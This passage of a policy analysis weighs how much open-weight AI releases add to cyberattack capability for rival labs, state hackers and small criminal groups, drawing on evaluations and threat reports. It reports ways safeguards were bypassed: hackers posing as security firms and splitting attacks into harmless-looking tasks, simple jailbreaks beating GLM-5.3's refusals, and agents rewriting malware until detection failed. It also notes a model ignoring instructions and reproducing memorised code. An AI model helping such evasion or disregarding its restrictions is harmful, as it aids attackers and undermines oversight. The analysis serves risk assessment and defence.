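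All these waits were observed while developers were racing one another and could study each other's published models. If one of the leaders stopped publishing, the others might slow down a little. The observed waits are therefore probably somewhat shorter than the true T_other, the wait that would have followed if the release had never happened.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure what the release would add to the models people already had. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see the most a well-funded attacker could get out of it. They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking)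 and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as an upper limit on what someone could get from a closed model by tricking it.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on a test of practical know-how, was slightly better than R1 at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and was clearly ahead only on a new set of troubleshooting questions. On long written answers, its differences from all three other open models were within the noise. Compared with o3, it scored one point higher on one of these four tests and lower on the rest. In hacking, where o3 was the only comparison, gpt-oss scored lower throughout, and neither model could complete a simulated network without hints.

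Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, and OpenAI released it partly for that reason. The comparison may overstate the increase, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss scored 140.8, below the Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier, although their uncertainty ranges overlap.

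The study also shows how quickly a baseline goes out of date. In a further set of tests, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to run, gpt-oss beat R1 by about 3 to 5 points. Those tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because both appeared after SecureBio had finished its analysis. An actor choosing a model in August 2025 had better alternatives than the ones in that comparison.

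### The argument that diffusion is inevitable

If an equally good open model usually appears within two or three months, holding one back may seem pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies believe that governments can no longer limit powerful hacking ability to well-meaning users.

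Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restrictions on closed models would mostly hold back defenders, who outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it. Attackers can already download models that are only a few months behind, strip out the safeguards and train them further, so they are unlikely to rely on closed services where a security team is watching.

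The number of developers is good evidence for this view. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open market as far more crowded. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists new models from five developers between 12 and 17 February 2026 alone.

But many of these models are poor substitutes for one another. One of the five has only 3 billion parameters and would not make up for the loss of a flagship. The models in the table above came from just three companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and Z.ai has led in hacking. If one of the four withheld its models, the others would probably fill the gap within a few months. If all four did, the next supplier might be Amazon, whose Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than K3.1 Pro on 3 December. That suggests an extra delay of about three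 months at first, assuming that American developers don't depend on the Chinese releases.

All four companies are also under the same government. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that in October China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware and restrictions on AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment. It's unclear how such rules would treat a general model that can hack mainly because it is good at coding, but they make it harder to argue that a company showing restraint must always act alone. Without them, each developer can keep justifying its releases by pointing to the others.

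Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that small steps can add up unnoticed when developers compare each release only with existing models. In the table, every model's range of uncertainty overlaps with the previous model's, so a developer who checked only against the latest open model might have found no clear improvement at any step. Yet Kimi K2.6 scored 9.4 points more than the DeepSeek-R1 from eleven months earlier, and their ranges don't overlap. That rise was larger than the 8-point gap between open models and the closed frontier.

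Wallace and colleagues recommend assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. One way to do this is to measure each new release against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available on a particular date.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A delay has value if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which gave them a head start before attackers had access to similarly capable models.

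Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this argument, and the figure of 10,000 counts all the flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) used the Firefox attacks mentioned earlier to show that a fix doesn't protect people until they install it. The sooner fixes reach users, the more a head start is worth. Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, so the benefit is real but very hard to quantify.

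The head start also existed because open developers needed time to catch up, not because they chose to wait. Project Glasswing is therefore good evidence that a head start of a few months is useful, but weaker evidence that an open developer could provide one by holding back a model that its rivals are about to match. By contrast, if Anthropic, a developer at the frontier, had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had them on the same day as defenders.

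Lambert (2026) considers that scenario in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine, with more security incidents but "an acceleration" rather than a "step change in risk". After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. "Acceleration" seems right, since open models reached a similar threshold about four months later anyway. How bad it would have been depends on how much of their work in those four months defenders could have done under attack.

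AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. The best closed models show defenders what anyone may be able to download in about half a year, which helps most if defenders can use those models themselves. According to Baptista, Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A delay in open releases may also delay repairs at organisations outside programmes like Glasswing.

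### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers also decide what goes into the models they publish. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how the model got better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

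The scores come from Moonshot's own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3%. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%, a gain of 57.2 points. The removal lowered its score to 81.0%, taking back 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro unfiltered, the best open score on this one test would have risen slightly, by 4.8 points. The filtered model that Moonshot released left that score unchanged.

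Moonshot instead compared K3.1 Pro with closed models. It said that it did not want open weights to extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This lag matters little to an attacker whom closed developers would turn away, because that attacker has to choose between K3.1 Pro and another open model.

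The effect may also be narrower than the test suggests. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in. Even without those skills, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. A long attack probably depends on general planning and coding skills at least as much as on specialist security knowledge, and Moonshot could hardly remove those general skills without ruining the model for ordinary users.

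## Actors that already have frontier compute and talent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gain almost no capability from an open release, because each already has a better model. The same goes for a government that can buy access to those models. When such developers publish weights themselves, they often keep a stronger model closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss was weaker than its closed o3 on most tests. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta distilled its open Glimmer models from its larger, closed Muse Spark, which means it trained the smaller models to imitate the larger one.

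If one of these developers lacked something that an open model offered, it would have the chips and staff to train a substitute. The hacking agencies of leading states can also keep using their existing methods. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional techniques, and points to the experience of companies that have paid for penetration tests, in which they hire people to attack them. This claim may be exaggerated, and it doesn't address how many targets one team can attack at once. But it suggests that B, the value of the next-best alternative, is high for these agencies even without AI.

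### How far Kimi K3 was behind

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts from a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. The last and most serious step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The other test is the 32-step simulated network AISI had used on earlier models. The table also includes the US average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

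| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

An actor that already had one of the leading US models gained nothing from K3 on ExploitBench, because K3 scored 32.2 and the US model scored 76.2. The gain would still have been zero if K3 had scored twice as high. An actor whose best alternative was GLM-5.2 gained 7.8 points.

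K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest public closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. An intelligence agency would probably care about that difference because a failed attempt can alert the target, although the simulation had no penalty for setting off alarms.

These results also show that a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as equal at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but by July the best US models scored three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The gap can also close quickly, as K3.1 Pro's later results on AISI's newer networks showed.

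The comparison doesn't apply equally to every actor in this class. AISI and CAISI ran the US models without the system-level safeguards that are active in the public versions. The developers can use their own models that way, and the US military may have nearly the same access. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. A foreign intelligence agency with an ordinary account can't count on having safeguards lifted, so its B is below 76.2 by an unknown amount.

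### What rival developers use

Meta has frontier-scale resources and has still used other companies' open models. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Meta was training a new model, codenamed Avocado, with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) said Avocado might be closed.

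The information came from unnamed sources, and the summary doesn't explain what the outside models contributed. They may have generated training examples or graded answers. Meta's previous open model, Llama 4, had disappointed, so the outside models may well have been better than Meta's own at some of the work. Computing power and talent don't guarantee that B is always high. The savings could also be large, since experiments and data take up most of a frontier developer's computing budget.

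Several Chinese developers targeted closed models instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories of using networks of fake accounts to distill Claude without permission. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Anthropic made these attributions itself, as the company whose model was allegedly distilled.

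Anthropic claims that developers of some of the best open models went to great trouble to learn from closed ones. If so, they presumably thought they could learn more from Claude than from each other's weights, which they could download for free. That would support the view that an open-weight release behind the frontier gives actors with frontier compute and talent little new capability.

Distillation might also explain K3's weak results on ExploitBench. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. Anthropic's account of Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, partly fits this explanation. Z.ai reportedly tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

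However, Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. K3 may also have had less of the security training that Moonshot credited for K3.1 Pro's higher exploit scores.

### A model that no supplier can withdraw

In early 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the US military's classified systems, where it ran through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. A military can therefore run a model on isolated machines without open weights, as long as the supplier keeps agreeing to the arrangement.

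Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over how the military could use Claude. A senior official told Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. The Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", and in May it announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Michael said the department now had "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary".

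One of the eight is Nvidia, whose agreement covers its open Nemotron models. TechSpot notes that the military can inspect these models and adapt them to particular uses. Most of the others sell closed models or cloud computing, so the Pentagon probably gets more of its independence from having several suppliers than from open weights. It was unclear in May whether all eight companies were authorised to start work on the classified networks.

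An open model is still the only one of these options that the Pentagon could keep using if every supplier refused its terms. A weaker model held in reserve adds no capability while stronger ones are available, but it could matter a lot during a dispute or a war.

The Chinese military also seems to want models from domestic suppliers. An October 2025 Reuters report carried by NewsX found references to DeepSeek in a dozen tenders from military bodies that year, and to Alibaba's models in only one. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a simulated network for cyber training that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack". Analysts cited by Taiwan News see a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology.

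Tenders show what military units wanted to buy, which may differ from what they used. Publication may also have mattered less here than the models' Chinese origin, because DeepSeek could have supplied its weights to the army privately. Publication does let any unit or contractor start work without asking the company.

### Why state-linked hackers used closed models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign on its service and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against about 30 organisations. The group used Anthropic's service even though a state hacking group that wanted to avoid attention would seem to have good reasons to run an open model on its own servers.

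The hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They got past its refusals by pretending to work for security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

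Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, takes a well-funded group's choice of Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek as a sign of the American lead. That seems plausible, because if the group accepted the risk of Anthropic watching it, the open and domestic models of the time were probably worse for the job or harder to use. The choice also suggests that the group had no comparable private model, or at least none available to the team that used Claude.

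The security blog mbgsec (2025) rates the group less highly, as capable but not sophisticated. It also criticizes Anthropic for publishing no technical data that outsiders could use to investigate the attack. If the blog is right, we can learn less from the case about what the best state agencies have.

But other state-linked groups have made similar choices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers linked to China and North Korea who used Google's closed Gemini models to study software flaws. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian operation whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a well-known state hacking group. When security software detected the operation's malware, its AI agents rewrote the code until the software no longer recognised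 it.

Midnight Blizzard was breaking into organisations long before Claude existed. The group gained speed and labour from Claude, which Saxe's argument about skilled teams doesn't cover. The gains can also be small. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that one group of Chinese-language hackers used ChatGPT mainly to write deceptive emails and debug their tools, and got no new offensive capability from it. These hackers also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek.

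The best closed models may be the wrong comparison for these groups. In the hacking operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on the more capable Fable or Mythos. By June, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although newer Opus models were available by then. So open models were much closer to the closed models attackers were misusing than the K3 evaluation suggests.

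Convenience probably explains some of the remaining preference for closed models. A hacker with an account doesn't need a server full of GPUs. Criminals in Anthropic's report also ran attacks on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names. State groups could do the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can see misuse only on their own services, so what they find doesn't show how many state groups avoid closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes this limit in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* and adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

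### Secrecy

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides rare evidence of what happens after a closed model refuses a request. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

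The user's reports also described teams running DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, and 300 people working on such operations in one province. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models. Still, it seems plausible that a provincial police team would need open weights even in a country with several leading AI companies, since a state's best models aren't necessarily available to all its employees. OpenAI discovered the operation only because someone kept using ChatGPT for the paperwork.

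Using an open model through its developer's own service doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to track one person. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers could have avoided this by running published weights on their own machines.

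A hacking group may accept a less capable model in exchange for secrecy. When Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign, it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities. If the group had run an open model privately, the victims might still have noticed the intrusion, but no AI company could have warned them. The Pentagon gains less secrecy from open weights because it can already run closed models on classified networks.

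### Cost, and the limits of the zero

Open models can also save these actors money. The lower cost per task that AISI measured matters little to a rich agency with one important target, but more to an agency that wants to scan thousands of systems. Hackers who use stolen API keys save nothing by switching to open models, and may end up paying for their own servers.

Most of these actors therefore gain almost no raw capability from an open release, but they can gain substantial secrecy and independence, and their savings depend on how much they use the model. The capability gain stays this small only while open releases remain behind the frontier. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, rival developers and foreign intelligence agencies would gain capability too, because the developers could study and train on the model without fake accounts and the agencies could remove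 its safeguards.

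## Individuals and small groups in cyberattack and defence

An open-weight release that adds nothing to OpenAI's capabilities can still be very useful to a gang of five criminals, and to a volunteer who maintains free software and is not part of a programme like Project Glasswing.

### What small groups could already do

Criminals had plenty of help before open models became good at hacking. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes an underground economy of brokers who sell access to networks, services that move money, and marketplaces for attack tools.

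Few groups could break into well-defended, up-to-date software such as a web browser. One way is to exploit a flaw after the developer has fixed it in public code but before the fix reaches users. Ament and colleagues note that this used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

An open model can give an individual or small group a skill they lacked, speed up their routine work, or let them work without a supplier watching. The value of each benefit depends on what was holding them back. In an invented example, a break-in takes 100 hours, including 10 spent writing attack code. A model that wrote the code instantly would save 10 hours, while one that halved the time for every task would save 50. But if nobody in the group could write the code, the first model would make the break-in possible.

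Saxe thinks that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could change it by helping with many tasks at once. Criminals could then manage teams of hacking agents and check on them only occasionally. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar worries among security researchers in June, when GLM-5.2 came close to the skills of the leading closed models at roughly half the running cost.

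On 1 July, Saxe wrote that AI had mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Saxe cited threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. These improvements seem more like extra labour than new skill. They predate GLM-5.3, the first open model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself.

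Freedom from monitoring matters more to a small group than to a state agency, which can fall back on its own tools if a developer closes its account. It has also become easier to get. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and Florian Brand discuss companies that rent out open models with the refusals removed. Their customers don't need a server or the skill to alter a model, although the companies can still keep logs.

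### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and considered it capable enough to need more safety testing before the weights were released. Until then, only selected security partners could use its hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

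After the two weeks, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models best at exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. At half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 160 gigabytes. Four H100s could hold them and would rent for about $8 an hour at the price quoted earlier, so a small group could afford to run the model privately.

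The delay probably helped a few defenders. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity and some about 40 years old. That is an average of about nine per project. A large company might fix nine flaws in two weeks, but a volunteer with a day job might not, and users would still have to install the fixes.

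Z.ai had commercial reasons to describe its model as powerful. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that by late June, Z.ai's Hong Kong shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, as GLM-5.2 drew attention. Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Its shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, though.

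Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe the same model as dangerous. It sells closed models, was limiting a similar capability to approved users, and has accused Z.ai of copying its work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a similar interest when he warned on 17 August about open models with near-frontier hacking skills. The companies disagreed about whether to publish such a model, but all had a reason to call it capable, so tests by other organisations are especially useful.

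### What GLM-5.3 could do in tests

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A 12% success rate would be too low for most software, but it can be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit just over 70% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the successes are likely to cluster on the easier flaws.

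CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues quote it, also found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Criminals couldn't get Mythos Preview, so an older open model is a better baseline for them. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is a large improvement for a model released about two months after its predecessor, though a doubled score needn't mean twice as many successful crimes.

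The AI security company Irregular used 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents to test whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. The model had to plan several dependent steps and recover from mistakes. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

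Tests based on well-known code may overstate how well a model would find flaws in software it has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Closed models also used memorised code.

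### Six Firefox releases and no Chrome

Epoch AI's results on Firefox are harder to attribute to memory, because Mozilla released the tested versions after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues designed the experiment to simulate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, who knew only what was public when each version came out. They gave the model up to 48 hours per version. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A Firefox user could have lost files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page.

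Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline environment. That is more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. The first criminal group to try this would probably pay between $1,000 and $16,000 per attack, and would need people who could do the preparation. A group that obtained a finished set-up might pay close to $1,000. The experiment is therefore better evidence of uplift for small skilled groups than for novices, at least until somebody packages the method.

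Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), however, reports that Anthropic found a smaller version of GLM-5.3, called Flash, had assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Both results could be right if Anthropic's test started from known flaws, as ExploitBench does, because attacking the version of Chrome that people currently use is harder.

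A browser attack doesn't earn a criminal anything by itself, either. Lambert points out that a flaw is only one stage of a longer process, in which the attacker also has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. In the invented 100-hour break-in, GLM-5.3 would have supplied the step the group couldn't do, but most of the other 90 hours of work would remain unless the model helped with those too.

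### How little the safeguards did

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do.

This comparison applies mainly to people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service. People running the model privately could remove the refusals, and altered copies were already circulating by the end of September. Stronger refusals would have required some effort from a skilled group and might have stopped an unskilled individual for a while.

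Monitoring by hosts could still have mattered, because most small groups would find it easier to rent access to a model than to run a server. But no provider, including Z.ai, blocked Epoch AI's work or refused its requests, so the researchers got most of the freedom of an open model without owning any hardware. They had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Such a case is hard for a host to judge, because Mozilla's own staff could send the same requests.

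### What followed in October

A wave of serious flaws and break-ins became public on 21 and 22 October, and some people called it "Black October". The most prominent case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The PHP team released emergency updates, and government agencies and media organisations were among those who responded. Many operators took their sites offline, but Popular AI (2026) stresses in *PHP2Shell* that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

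According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The model was almost certainly closed. AI also helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the repairs.

Another discovery was that eMudhra, an Indian company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, had some secret keys that were very easy to guess. One was the number 4. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) reports that a researcher claimed to have broken them with a single request to Claude, another closed model. The company is leaving the certificate business.

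Other incidents that week had less to do with finding flaws. Somebody published a password-stealing version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. The hosting company Zeabur is closing after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts. Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) also lists Linux vulnerabilities that someone accidentally posted in the wrong group chat, a leak that required no AI.

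Microsoft attributed one of the attacks, on the IT company ConnectWise, to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. According to Le Fil IA, the group used ARTEX, an open framework for directing AI agents through a break-in, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. Although ARTEX is open, the model behind it may not have been. The speed and scale fit Saxe's view that attackers gain labour from AI.

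AI companies can see misuse only on their own services, so a lack of attacks attributed to open models is weak evidence that criminals aren't using them.

A defender can use a closed model to find a flaw and publish a fix, and an attacker can then use an open model to turn the fix into an attack on people who haven't installed it. Epoch AI demonstrated the second step on Firefox. Programmes that give defenders early access to closed models may therefore give attackers more targets for a while, even though they make software safer in the end.

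### Lambert's argument and partial revision

On 6 October, before this wave, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, and that there was little public sign of change more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released. Blanco summarises the article as finding no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by that date. Lambert also treated the warnings about open models as a falsifiable prediction that these models would soon cripple essential systems in an unprecedented way, and expected that prediction to prove false.

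Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October and collected some of the warnings. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Lambert still found such language exaggerated, noting that the chaos had so far affected only people running large digital products, but gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability and accepted that the disruption could spread.

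October is a poor test of either position. PHP2Shell and the eMudhra keys would probably have come to light without any open model, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 was harmful. A quiet September doesn't show that it was safe either, because a group needs time to set up a new method and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Lambert's prediction also sets a high bar for harm, since a release could cause many additional thefts from small businesses without bringing down any public infrastructure.

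### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders outnumber attackers and can check software before releasing it. Saxe points out that they also have far more GPUs. Because they are already losing, they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly. Attackers, by contrast, had not revolutionised their operations even though tools for AI-written scams had been available for a few years. Saxe thinks defenders should use AI to fix the neglected basic weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as out-of-date software and accounts without a second login check.

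Open models could help defenders outside large companies, as Moonshot has also argued. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools as attackers. Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits from their use, but the argument is reasonable. A maintainer can scan a project's code cheaply with GLM-5.3, whereas a closed model might block the requests.

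But the advantages Saxe describes belong to defenders as a group, and attackers can choose which defender to attack. Google's GPUs don't help a volunteer whose project Google doesn't scan. A maintainer also has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything, and persuade users to install it. Z.ai found an average of nine flaws per project. If each took three hours to deal with (an invented figure), the maintainer would need 27 hours, or several weeks of evenings.

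The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw in GitLab, a tool that many organisations use to store and manage code, had the highest possible severity score. It affected 12 years of releases on servers that organisations run themselves. GitLab could publish a fix, but each organisation had to install it to be protected.

Even capable people can miss a vulnerability when they upgrade software. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, a free operating system, upgraded their GitLab server but still had a vulnerable version of Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses. They discovered this after somebody tried to exploit it, and then rebuilt the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

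Timing is a problem for large projects as well. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A fix that became public just after one update would wait almost seven days, even if it went into the next one. An attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have about five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. These changes would help most where updates install automatically, as in a browser, and much less on servers that people have to upgrade by hand.

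Defenders may also need more reliable models than attackers do. A hospital would care a lot if an agent damaged its servers, while an attacker might not. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did. According to Pogorelec, Irregular advises testing how well such models obey restrictions before giving them more access. Saxe has a related worry about Chinese models running commands on important systems, and wants American developers to publish stronger open models.

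The defenders' advantage seems real for organisations that have security staff and can update quickly. It's much less certain for small maintainers and the people who rely on their software. Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

### What withholding GLM-5.3 would have changed

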